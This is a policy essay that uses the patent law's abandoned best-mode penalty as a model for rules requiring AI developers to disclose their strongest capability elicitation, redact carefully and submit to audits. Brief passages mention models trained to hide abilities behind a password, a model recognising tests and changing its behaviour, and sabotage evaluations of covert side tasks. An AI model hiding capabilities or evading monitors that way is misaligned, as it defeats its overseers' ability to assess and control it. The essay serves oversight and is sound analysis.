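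| Examiners can reject an application that omits it | Yes, but they rarely see the evidence | Yes, but they rarely see the evidence |
| Courts can invalidate claims because of the omission | Yes | No |
| Courts can refuse to enforce the patent because of the omission | Yes, if the conduct was deceptive | No |

The Act applied only to proceedings that began on or after the day Obama signed it, so the old rule still governed earlier suits. On September 22, six days after the signing, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2011) granted partial summary judgment of invalidity in one such suit for failure to disclose the best mode.

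The House Judiciary Committee justified the change by describing the inquiry as inherently subjective and the rule as unique to the United States. It also worried that an inventor's best mode might be obsolete by the time of a lawsuit. But it kept the duty to disclose because it considered disclosure part of an "important tradeoff" that underlies the patent laws.

A disclosure may be obsolete, and so worth less to the public, by the time the patent expires, but that does not make a violation harder to establish. The test concerns what the inventor knew when applying. Rubright's failure to name R-4467 would have been just as clear if everyone had switched to another plastic by 1990. Competitors can also learn from a patent as soon as it is public, long before they are free to use the invention.

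The rule's subjectivity made it hard to apply, but much more so in some cases than in others. It might be almost impossible to prove which of four similar compounds an inventor privately preferred, but it was easier to prove that Rubright preferred the only material he had ever used. In 2011, shortly before the Act, the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that Wellman, which was suing the chemicals maker Eastman, had failed to disclose its best mode. According to the law firm Finnegan, the trial court had decided the issue on summary judgment, which a court grants only when the important facts aren't in real dispute.

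Section 15 applies whether or not a violation can be proved. If *Chemcast* arose today, Arco could present the same purchasing records and the court could reach the same conclusion about what Rubright knew, but Chemcast would keep its claim. Congress removed the consequence of a violation but left unchanged the standard of proof and the rules on whose knowledge counts, the filing date and labeling.

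That choice probably also made violations harder to discover. Vacca expects patent owners to resist requests for documents about best mode, since it can no longer affect the outcome of a case. *The Inventor's Burden*, from the law firm Sunstein, predicts that accused infringers who believe a patent leaves out something important will argue lack of enablement instead. That argument would not have helped Arco, because other suppliers could have provided a material that worked.

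### A duty without a penalty

Chiang (2011), in *Guest Post on Best Mode*, compares Congress to a parent who tells a child not to play with matches, then promises not to punish the child and says nobody will be watching for an hour. If the house burns down, Chiang argues, the parent was either remarkably naive or never sincere. He was replying to law professor Christal Sheppard, who had written that the decision makers "absolutely contemplated" this result. His reply is partly fair, but it assumes that inventors, like the child, will break the rule as soon as they can do so safely.

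Markham, who had proposed a version of the compromise before Congress adopted it, expected many inventors to comply. Honest inventors would do so because it was the law, and others because they feared that Congress might restore the penalty or that a court would treat deliberate concealment as inequitable conduct. The final text seems to have removed the risk of an inequitable conduct finding. Vacca argues that the words "otherwise unenforceable" rule out that defense when it is based on best mode, because Congress knew that accused infringers often presented best mode violations as inequitable conduct.

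Some inventors have selfish reasons to disclose the best mode. Once an inventor publishes it, a competitor can't later patent it, and a detailed specification lets the inventor fall back on narrower claims if a court invalidates the broad ones. These incentives are weakest when the inventor can easily hide the best mode inside a factory, which is also when the public most needs the rule.

*The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode* (2012), an essay by Petherbridge and Rantanen in the *UCLA Law Review*'s online edition, predicts that compliance will depend on where the lawyers trained. American patent lawyers learned to include the best mode, often work from templates with a section for the "preferred embodiment", and promised to obey the patent office's rules when they were licensed. Foreign lawyers have none of these reasons to include it, and there is no longer a penalty for leaving it out. Congress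 wanted to stop disadvantaging foreign inventors, but American companies may keep publishing their most valuable methods while foreign competitors keep theirs secret, which would put the American companies at a disadvantage.

The mechanism is plausible, but the essay includes no count of what applicants disclosed after the Act, and 2012 was almost certainly too early for one. The difference should also shrink as American lawyers who never practiced under the old penalty replace those who did.

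Petherbridge and Rantanen's *In Memoriam Best Mode* identifies a benefit of the rule that both sides in Congress had overlooked. Disclosing the best mode keeps more of the possible improvements on an invention free from further patents, because an invention qualifies for a patent only if it would not have been obvious to a skilled person who knew everything already public. If Markham's chemist publishes the advantage of adding water, the chemist can't patent that step later, and small variations on it may be too obvious for anyone to patent. If the chemist hides the step, the chemist may be able to patent it years later as a separate improvement, and that patent would expire later than the first.

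Their argument counters the complaint that the rule merely duplicated enablement, because an enabling description of the dry process would reveal nothing about water. It doesn't establish how often inventors would get a second patent this way, and the essay gives no examples of anyone who did.

Vacca considers whether the patent office could enforce the duty. Its rules already let examiners require information from applicants, and they could ask every inventor whether there was a best mode and which passage disclosed it. A knowingly false answer could be a federal crime with a sentence of up to five years, and a lawyer who helped with one could face discipline. But the office would still need evidence that the answer was false, and section 15 had removed the main way of getting it. Prosecutors also have only five years to bring charges, and disputes over patents often arise after that. Vacca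 concludes that these measures would be ineffective and might discourage honest applicants, and that Congress should repeal the duty.

*The "New Kawai"* (Wegner, 2016) also favors repeal, but for the opposite reason. Wegner argues that a foreign applicant can still lose a patent over the duty, which most commentators treated as having no remaining force. Examiners can still reject an application for omitting the best mode. More importantly, applicants who file abroad first usually need American law to treat their foreign filing date as their US filing date.

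Suppose a Japanese company files at home in March, a competitor publishes the same idea in July, and the company files in the United States the following February. The July publication may make the American patent invalid unless the company can claim the March date. Before 2011, courts gave an applicant the earlier date only if the earlier application had disclosed the best mode. The America Invents Act expressly removed that condition for earlier American applications, but not for foreign ones. A challenger might therefore argue that the company can't claim the March date because its Japanese application omitted the best mode, and then use the July publication to attack the patent. This would avoid arguing that the omission itself makes the patent invalid, which the Act forbids.

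Robert Armitage, a principal author of much of the Act, and Joe Matal, a congressional staff member who worked on it, disagree with Wegner. They argue that the text on foreign applications never mentioned best mode, so Congress had nothing to delete. In their view, courts had added the condition only to treat foreign and American applications alike, and should now drop it for the same reason. Theirs is probably the better reading of what Congress intended, but both men wrote after the Act had passed, and courts give such explanations little weight. The Federal Circuit had not decided the question when Wegner wrote.

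Wegner drafted a short bill that would have deleted the best mode duty from the statute. Armitage recalled that simple repeal had not been politically possible in 2011. Under the USPTO manual, last modified in March 2026, inventors must still disclose their best mode, and examiners should assume that they have.

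## How a legal standard could define the strongest elicitation

Patent law defined the best mode as whatever the inventor thought best on the day of filing. Lawmakers who want developers to report their strongest elicitation could choose from at least four definitions: the strongest method the developer knows, the strongest method in the field, the strongest method a plausible attacker could manage, or any method the developer can defend as adequate. The choice can determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold.

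Suppose there are four ways to test Heron, whose maker must add protections at a score of 40:

| Set-up | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One line of instruction | 14 |
| Command line and ten tries | 33 |
| Command line, ten tries and fine-tuning | 52 |
| Command line, ten tries, fine-tuning and a technique that a university group has published | 58 |

The company has obtained every score except the 58, because nobody there has read the university group's paper.

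### The strongest method the developer knows

A clause based on knowledge might read:

> A developer that reports a dangerous-capability result must also report the highest score it has obtained with that model on those tasks and describe any untried method it believes would score higher.

Heron's maker would have to report the result of 52. It would also have to mention the scaffold its product team built for customers if anyone believed that scaffold would do better, but it would not have to mention the university group's technique.

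A regulator could prove a breach with a test log that predates the report and contains a higher score. This is easier than proving that an inventor hid the best mode, because the scores rank the methods and the regulator doesn't have to establish which one the company privately preferred. For methods the developer never tried, the regulator would still need evidence of what the developer believed, such as an engineer's message recommending the product scaffold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, asks them to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. A developer that kept the same records would preserve most of the evidence a regulator would want.

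A company could technically comply but defeat the clause's purpose by running its best method on only 90 of the 100 tasks, or on a slightly later version of the model, and then arguing that it had no comparable score. To prevent this, the clause would have to cover similar sets of tasks and similar versions of the model.

As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests developing the method on 70 to 80 percent of the tasks and keeping the rest for the final run, so that luck doesn't inflate the highest score. If Heron's testers held back 25 tasks and the model solved 13, its score would still be 52 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 70 percent. That range includes the company's threshold, so the testers would need a larger set of tasks.

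### The state of the art in the field

Europe's Code of Practice already sets a standard of this type. A stricter version could include a date:

> A developer must test with elicitation at least as strong as the best methods published 60 days or more before its report.

Heron's maker would have to find the university group's paper, run the technique and report the score of 58. A regulator would need to show when the paper came out, that the technique suits hacking tasks, and that Heron scores higher with it, but what the company's staff knew would be irrelevant.

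The strongest elicitation is hard to define because experts can disagree in good faith about which method is best. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the American standards institute, says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". UK AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and finds that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A technique that adds six points to Heron's score might lower another model's.

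Lawmakers could reduce the disagreement by naming a published guide. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is an obvious candidate because the network's ten members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. But it excludes agentic evaluations such as Heron's hacking tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Another candidate is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that draws mainly on the European Code. It covers agents, but METR wrote that it did not believe the November 2025 version was state-of-the-art.

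A company could follow a guide while keeping a better method to itself. If the best published technique got Heron only to 45, its developer could comply without reporting the 52. This is a realistic worry because METR expects developers to have significantly better agents than the baseline ones it provides. The clause should require the stronger of the best published method and the developer's own.

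### What a plausible attacker could do

> For each threat, a developer must state the attacker's assumed access, skill and budget, and report the highest score such an attacker could obtain.

A criminal gang with an ordinary customer account could not fine-tune Heron, so it might score 33. An intelligence service that had stolen the weights could fine-tune the model and read the university group's paper, and would score 58. A company that writes its own scenarios would have a reason to choose the gang scenario, as under the European Code.

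Vague scenarios make a developer's assumptions about attackers' resources hard to challenge. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer's framework a score of 75 percent for matching its elicitation to attackers' efforts. In the framework, the developer names several techniques and promises to extrapolate to the resources that attackers would have, but doesn't specify those resources. If developers gave figures, a regulator could test them. If Heron's maker had assumed that attackers had a budget of $5,000, evidence that gangs already spend $50,000 on similar attacks would show that assumption to be unreasonable. So would an internal security review concluding that an outsider could steal the weights. A regulator could also write the scenarios itself.

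This standard relates the score to a particular harm more directly than the other standards do, and it spares developers from testing methods that nobody would use. But it can't be applied when the danger is that the model will act on its own, because there is no attacker whose skill the testers could match.

### A declared assumption that the developer must justify

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose putting the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that relies on evaluations would publish the assumptions behind its safety argument and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications. The developer could withhold details that would themselves be dangerous, such as a new way of causing harm.

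They identify three assumptions behind tests of an existing model:

- The developer has considered every way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous activity those tasks represent. This is false if there is another route to the same harm that doesn't require the tested skill.
- The testers have adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

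Forecasts about future models depend on seven more conditions. The developer must have foreseen the new threats. It must have identified abilities that always appear before the dangerous ones, measured them with valid tasks and elicited them adequately. Those abilities must appear early enough to leave time to stop. The developer must also track everything that makes models more capable and use that information to forecast accurately.

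Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify the elicitation assumption for misuse if its testers have advantages that attackers lack. For example, the testers might fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. To rule out harm by a model acting on its own, testers would have to come close to the true limit of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart consider it unclear how anyone could currently justify a claim to have done so.

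Regulators could halt development and some deployments if the tests revealed unacceptable danger, if the developer supplied no list of assumptions, or if its justifications for them were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Developers should probably still run tests whose assumptions they can't justify, but they could not use the results to argue that a model is safe.

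A clause limited to elicitation might read:

> A developer that relies on a low score must publish why it believes its elicitation was adequate, and may not release the model until independent reviewers accept its reasons.

The best evidence Heron's maker could offer is a positive control. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* explains that testers can measure how well a procedure works only by trying it on a reference model that is known to have the capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses *q*₁ for the rate at which the procedure elicits the behavior if the model has the capability. Let *q*₀ be the rate at which it appears to do so if the model doesn't. By Bayes's rule, a failure to find the capability multiplies the odds that the model has it by

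(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

Suppose the company starts with even odds that Heron can carry out a certain attack, and the procedure never gives a false alarm. If the procedure finds the ability in 90 percent of capable models, a negative result lowers the probability to 9 percent, but if it finds the ability in only 20 percent of them, the probability is still 44 percent.

Testers can build suitable reference models. *The Elicitation Game* describes models trained to hide an ability unless the user supplies a password, so the testers know the ability is there. The control is less informative if Heron recognizes tests and changes its behavior while the reference model doesn't.

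Under this standard, a regulator could block a release because its justification was weak, without having to prove what the company knew. A company could comply superficially by writing that experienced staff used standard industry methods and by choosing reviewers who hope to be hired again. It could also defend its 14 without mentioning the 52, unless the law also required it to disclose the evidence against each assumption.

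The halt is the hardest part of the proposal to adopt. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict regulator would have to stop work on the most capable models immediately. A regulator hoping to avoid that would be tempted to accept boilerplate justifications. But lawmakers could adopt the declaration and the outside review without the halt, which would still make it harder to present a score of 14 as reassuring.

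### Replacing one best method with a curve

Even within one company, the strongest method can vary with the task and the budget. Suppose Heron's second team tries two ways of spending the same money on the fine-tuned model:

| Spending per task | Score with one long run | Score with ten short tries |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 21 | 30 |
| $20 | 44 | 52 |
| $200 | 66 | 57 |

Ten short tries work better at $2 and $20 per task, but one long run works better at $200. If the law required a company to report only its strongest method, the answer would depend on how much the company had chosen to spend. If it required the best score at each budget, the company would report 30, 52 and 66, and readers could see that Heron crosses 40 somewhere between $2 and $20.

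McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a function of computation for this reason. Scores at high levels of computation indicate what well-funded attackers could do, and scores at low levels indicate what almost anyone could do. The company would therefore not have to choose a single attacker scenario.

The law would also have to say where the curve may stop. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast a score is still rising at the largest budget, *B*, by comparing it with the score at half that budget:

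*g* = (S(*B*) − S(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result, *g*, is in points per tenfold increase in spending, and the paper describes anything below 1 as weak remaining growth. If Heron scored 61 at $100 and 66 at $200, *g* would be about 17, so the company would have stopped well before the score leveled off. A law could require developers either to continue until *g* falls below a set value or to state that the score was still rising.

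Under another stopping rule, from METR's template, testers run an agent until its performance starts to plateau or the run costs as much as paying a skilled person to do the task. At $150 an hour, that would allow $300 for a two-hour task and $3,000 for a twenty-hour one. It makes sense for the limit to grow with the length of the task, because AISI finds that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and none could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Still, some attackers would pay more than the human rate, since it is hard to hire an expert to commit a crime.

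A company could technically satisfy a curve requirement by reporting results at three budgets that are too small, such as 50 cents, $1 and $2, so the regulator should set the budgets. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it defines by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. Reports should give the budget in tokens as well as dollars, because falling prices make the same score cheaper to obtain.

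### Whose knowledge counts

The people who write a company's safety report may not know the company's best elicitation methods. The product team has the scaffold that customers use, researchers may have a better way to use computation, and an outside contractor may have found a good prompt. If the law counted only the evaluation team's knowledge, a company could keep that team uninformed, as the Federal Circuit allowed Glaxo to do with its inventor.

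The company should answer for all of them, because it controls who shares information with whom. METR's template suggests questions to ask. One is whether someone with general experience of language models could match the company's "best-observed capabilities" using a simple scaffold and the evaluators' access. Another is whether the model has outsized capabilities that depend on a tool, setting or elicitation method the evaluators don't have. Under the template, several internal researchers then check the answers for important omissions. METR based the list partly on information it received for its own evaluation of GPT-5, so at least some of the questions are practical for a large developer to answer.

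It would be unfair to punish a company because one engineer among thousands had an idea and told nobody. The law could deal with this by defining knowledge:

> A developer knows whatever a reasonable inquiry among the staff and contractors who work on the model would have revealed.

Before each report, Heron's evaluation team would send its method and score to the product and research teams and ask whether they could get a higher score. The company would be responsible for the score of 52, since the second team logged it, and for the product scaffold, since its builders would have mentioned it. It would not be responsible for an idea an engineer kept private. If the company never asked, it would be treated as if it knew what the teams would have answered.

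### The incentive not to look

A duty to report what anyone in the company knows doesn't help if nobody there has run a stronger test. Like the best mode rule, a duty based on knowledge rewards not looking for a better method. Heron's maker would have been better off never commissioning the second team, so the duty could make evaluations worse.

A minimum search effort would remove most of this advantage. METR's guidelines contain a procedure that a law could adapt. Using a separate set of practice tasks, testers first fix all the superficial failures and then address the remaining causes of failure. They may stop after the five most important causes if fixing those only reveals new types of failure. They then run the real test and explain each failure, and an outsider can check the explanations against the transcripts. METR describes these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned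 guesses", so a regulator should expect to revise them.

A company could meet a minimum-hours requirement by giving the job to someone inexperienced. A positive control would catch some of these cases, because a careless procedure would also fail to find the ability in the reference model.

The cost depends on how much searching the law requires. One question in METR's template is whether the developer spent at least one full-time week eliciting capabilities on complex agentic tasks. Suppose that week costs $6,000 in salary. Testing three set-ups on 100 tasks, five times each, would add $15,000 at AISI's average price for long hacking runs, bringing the total for hacking alone to $21,000. Testing biology would probably cost more because it needs specialists, and serious fine-tuning could raise the cost of either.

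Spending $21,000 on each type of risk is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, but it could be a burden for a small company that adapts someone else's model. The International Network's guide leaves open which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

METR's template allows lighter elicitation for models that are substantially behind the frontier in measured capabilities or training computation. This rule is better than excusing developers whose first score is far below the threshold, because a developer can't easily make its training computation look small by writing a bad prompt. A rule based on first scores would have excused Heron's maker, whose score of 14 was low only because the test was weak. Small developers could also reuse the original developer's elicitation results, if the original developer had to share them.

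### What should trigger an update

Some elicitation methods don't exist yet when a company files its report. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out hidden capabilities in models long after the models were released. A rule that covered only what the company knew on the day of release, as the best mode rule covered only what the inventor knew on the filing date, would miss methods discovered later.

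Under both the European Code and METR's template, the company largely decides when its report needs updating. Under the template, the company sends regulators an update within five business days of confirming it. A law would need to define more precisely when an update is required.

A company should have to update its disclosure whenever a new result crosses a threshold, or whenever falling prices bring a dangerous score within the budget of an attacker the company had ruled out. This rule would work better than one based on the size of the gain. If the threshold were 40, one extra point would matter for a model that scored 39, while a model that scored 5 could gain twenty points without changing any decision.

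Companies would still have to run the new methods to learn that a threshold had been crossed, so they would again have an incentive not to test. A scheduled retest every six months would address this. It should apply even if the model hasn't changed, because elicitation methods keep improving. Companies could limit the work by testing only the most promising new methods and stopping once they withdraw the model, although withdrawal does little once people have downloaded the weights.

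### Adding a safety margin instead

A simpler law would require developers to add a fixed number of points to their scores, whatever method they used, before comparing them with a threshold. Nobody would need to establish what a developer knew or which method was best, and developers could keep their techniques secret.

The margin has to be based on evidence, which METR (2024) tried to provide. It tested agents on 195 tasks, most unrelated to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's training after the initial phase raised GPT-4's success rate from 5 to 30 percent with the same simple scaffold. METR's own prompts, tools and extra computation raised it to 38 percent, a further gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to increase an agent's capability dramatically once the developer has trained it competently, though it still expected substantial room for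 improvement.

A regulator reading this in 2024 might have chosen a margin of 8 points. That would have raised Heron's score from 14 to 22, well below the threshold of 40, although the model can score at least 52. Even a margin of 25 points would have raised the score only to 39.

Newer models make the problem worse. In METR's experiment, performance leveled off by 500,000 tokens per task, but AISI warns that a recent model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. If the threshold were 20 percent and the margin 10 points, a regulator would add the margin to the 5 percent result, get 15 percent, and treat the model as safe, even though it could reach 30 percent.

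A margin large enough for every case would be far too large for some. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, bigger budgets added about 12 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on another. A flat 12-point margin would only cover the average gain on the first benchmark, yet it would be forty times the measured gain on the second. It would also penalize careful developers, because a company that had already found the 52 would have to add the same margin as one that had stopped at 14.

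Margins work better as a reason to test further. METR (2024) suggests setting very conservative thresholds because evaluations are uncertain, and pausing to develop better evaluations if a score is worrying. A rule based on margins could require a developer whose score is within 30 points of the threshold to search harder for stronger elicitation before relying on that score. This would apply to Heron, whose score of 14 is 26 points below the threshold of 40.

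A regulator would still need to know how large elicitation gaps usually are for each type of test. METR's template proposes basing the allowance for under-elicitation on historical precedent. Companies hold most of the data on past gaps, so a regulator would have to make developers report them before it could choose the allowance well.

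## Whether the methods should go to the public, auditors or the regulator

A developer could tell a regulator how it elicited a model's capabilities without publishing the method. Researchers, auditors and regulators would use that information differently, and none of them needs all of it.

### What each recipient can do with the method

Published details let outside experts find weaknesses that the developer's staff missed. If Heron's maker discloses that it tested the model with one line of instruction and no tools, any researcher can object that this was too little. Once Heron is on sale, the researcher can also try a better scaffold. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three model reports with the STREAM standard, argues that more detail would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. However, McCaslin and colleagues note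 that even a very detailed report may not allow exact replication, because the test may have used a private model, scaffold or set of questions.

Outsiders also compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses an independent review panel and a company survey to grade developers on areas including risk assessment and information sharing. But its graders depend on what companies publish or choose to tell them.

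Auditors can see much more. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, it asked outside reviewers to examine its fine-tuning experiments. METR (2025) received a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data, and transcripts from a trial on an earlier model. METR noticed that ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the experts, so a low score on it could determine whether a model counted as dangerous. METR could hardly have known from the scores alone to recommend training on material closer to the test. OpenAI followed the recommendation by adding protocols with deliberate errors.

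OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation, but it had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. When METR asked which scores would put a model in the High category, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them. A regulator with legal powers could have insisted on an answer.

A regulator could also compare methods across the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR needed their cooperation. METR let them redact non-public information or withdraw without public notice, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between them. If three companies reported that a certain kind of scaffold added 20 points on hacking tests, a regulator could ask Heron's maker why it hadn't tried one, though the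 regulator would have to avoid revealing a competitor's design.

### The trade-secret objection

A developer that published its best scaffold would let competitors copy it and, unlike an inventor with a patent, would get no exclusive rights in return. The software that helps Heron find a weakness in a network may also be what customers pay for. A good fine-tuning recipe may take months of failed experiments to find, and a list of the failures would save competitors from repeating them. A company that had to publish whatever its safety team used might also keep its best tools from that team, which would make its evaluations worse.

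American law protects much of this information as trade secrets. Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that a trade secret generally has to be information that the public doesn't know, that the company takes steps to protect, and that is commercially valuable because it is secret.

Giving Heron ten tries at each task would fail the first requirement, since everyone in the field knows the technique. The worked solutions in its fine-tuning data would probably meet both, if the company restricted access to them. It is less clear whether the score of 52 would qualify. Hattingh thinks trade secrets could include the mere fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability, as well as knowledge of what doesn't work and testing procedures. Companies outside AI have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and workforce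 diversity data.

Courts often decide whether a trade secret claim is valid only when somebody challenges it. Until then, a company can redact anything that is arguably a trade secret, including details it wants to hide for other reasons.

The Constitution may also limit what a law can make public. Trade secrets are a form of property, and the government may owe compensation if it destroys their value by publishing them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data it submitted later without that promise. The main question is whether the company had a reasonable expectation of secrecy when it invested in the information.

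Lawmakers therefore have a reason to set the rules early. California already lets developers redact trade secrets, and developers could argue that they have come to rely on this. They may not have firm expectations yet, since Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) found companies unsure how to protect trade secrets under the new law. Sending the details to a regulator in confidence should raise fewer constitutional problems, because competitors would not see the details.

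Some researchers would keep certain methods even from the government. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a federal office that would receive reports of dangerous capabilities, including a full account of the evaluations and their results. The reports would leave out fine-tuning techniques, on the grounds that they are commercially sensitive and that thieves might steal them to build competing systems. Applied strictly, this rule would let a regulator see that Heron scored 33 in one test and 52 in another, but not that fine-tuning explained the difference.

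The objection is convincing for code, prompts and training data, but much weaker for the type of method and the number of attempts, which some companies already publish. A competitor would learn little from reading that Heron's maker had fine-tuned the model on solved hacking problems.

### The misuse objection

Testers who find a way to raise Heron's score from 14 to 52 have also found a way for an attacker to do it. In a sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation. An attacker who read a complete account would get the results of that work without doing it. The proposed duty would be riskier than ordinary scientific publication because developers would have to identify the strongest known method and report its score. Attackers would then not have to work out which of thirty published techniques was worth trying.

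Publication also can't be undone. A company can block a known jailbreak on its own service, but it can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Even a failed experiment could help an attacker by showing which approach to skip.

In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) say that a company or country may benefit from warning others, even competitors, that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. But they also say that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, rather than just testing them, "could be sensitive to share". The proposed duty makes it hard to separate eliciting from testing, because the strongest elicitation is part of the test.

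A fine-tuning recipe would help anyone who had Heron's weights, and a prompt that gets past the model's refusals could work for any customer. This is a good reason to withhold working prompts and training data, especially in biology, but not to withhold the score or the fact that testers used fine-tuning, since published research already describes fine-tuning models for hacking and biology.

### A disclosure in three parts

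Both objections mostly concern the details someone would need to repeat the method. A company could publish the type of method, the budget and the score, and let auditors inspect the details on its own systems. The regulator would receive a standard summary for comparing companies, along with information about the threat that is too sensitive for the public or a private auditor.

Suppose Heron's maker also runs an 80-question biology test on why lab procedures with harmless organisms failed. The company's policy requires extra protections if a model answers at least 48 questions correctly. The released model gets 18 right with one try at each question. A helpful-only version with web search, fine-tuning and five tries at each question gets 54 right.

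| | Public report | Auditors, on the company's systems | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 80 questions on failed procedures, with a harmless example | Every question and the answer key | The dangerous activity that the test represents, and why |
| Method | Helpful-only model, web search, fine-tuning on laboratory reports, five tries | Prompts, scaffold code, training data and all 400 transcripts | How much each technique added, in a format common to all developers |
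| Budget | 500,000 tokens per try | Logs of all runs, including abandoned ones | Estimated cost to each type of attacker |
| Score | 18 and 54, with the threshold of 48 | The score for each run | Which dangerous steps the model could help with |
| Untried methods | One stronger scaffold, not yet tested | Staff messages about the scaffold | The company's reason for not testing it and its deadline for doing so |

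The public column shows that the model crosses the threshold and that the first test missed this, but it would not let a reader reproduce the 54. If the company planned to release the weights, the regulator might also let it describe the fine-tuning data less specifically, because anyone with the weights could use the hint.

The regulator doesn't need to receive the scaffold code or training data routinely. It could order the company to produce them if an auditor found a problem. This would address much of the concern that O'Brien and colleagues raised, and officials would still know that the company had used fine-tuning.

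A private auditor might have to report to the regulator against the company's wishes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that treat assessors' own work as confidential and require them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. One excerpt allows disclosures that the law requires. A statute could therefore direct auditors to send their complete findings to the regulator, even if they had already signed a contract with that exception.

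### What redaction hides

Companies would still want to remove parts of the public report. Outsiders have little evidence of how companies redact what they file under current laws, partly because some of those filings are secret. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), the summaries California receives about risks from companies' internal use of their models are exempt from public-records requests. The clearest evidence of redaction from 2026 comes from reports that Anthropic published voluntarily.

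METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compared the public and complete versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the passages affected METR's disagreements with the report. It concluded that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm and add little to public understanding, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. One of the four passages removed to protect intellectual property contained commercially sensitive information instead.

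Anthropic's report left out more important information without marking a redaction. Anthropic had tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and its system card called the score an approximate upper bound under maximal elicitation. METR expected that further training could raise the score. But Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported.

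A rule that only limits redactions would not catch this kind of omission. The law would need a fixed list of items, such as the score under each method, that the company must either fill in or visibly redact. Heron's maker would then have to report the 54 or show that it had redacted a score.

A redaction mark doesn't always tell readers much. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell what it is about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later report in which the company withheld an entire incident that a Claude model reviewing the draft had judged to be among the most informative. The model's opinion is weak evidence that the company should have published the incident, but the public can't check the model's judgment or the company's.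 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists training methods and partner organizations as examples of what the company may redact, and sets a goal of having outside experts review its risk reports.

A redacted passage can be much more informative than a blank space. An example biology question from McCaslin and colleagues omits the organism and the procedure but gives the approximate length of the missing passages and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test. An expert could still judge what kind of work the model had to do.

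Auditors can also tell readers whether the missing material matters. When METR investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026, it stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. A law could require every auditor to make this statement, but it would depend on the auditor's judgment. In its review of four developers, METR acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details that the report does not specifically note.

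Hattingh proposes two legal changes. The first would stop companies from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. The law could name categories of such information, including "descriptions of techniques used for safety testing necessary to assess their adequacy". The second would require companies to submit their redactions and reasons to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. Heron's maker could then keep its training data secret, but probably not the fact that it had fine-tuned the model.

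He was writing in September 2025 about bills in four states. A law that makes a company describe and justify its redactions, as California's does, doesn't necessarily require an official to check them. Someone has to compare the public version with the original, and the company should not be able to replace that person easily.

### Whether a regulator can protect and read the files

A regulator that collected working methods from every developer would be a more attractive target for attackers than any single company. GPT-6 Astra succeeded against a deliberately hardened test network, so attackers might get into a government office's network too. The safest policy is to leave code, prompts and training data with the companies whenever an auditor can inspect them there.

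Even the summaries would need protection from hackers, public-records requests and careless sharing. O'Brien and colleagues would exempt trade secrets from release under the federal Freedom of Information Act and apply government security standards when officials share reports. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that state officials may pass certain reports to the legislature or other government bodies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. That wording leaves them a good deal of discretion, so a law on elicitation should specify who may receive the regulator's files.

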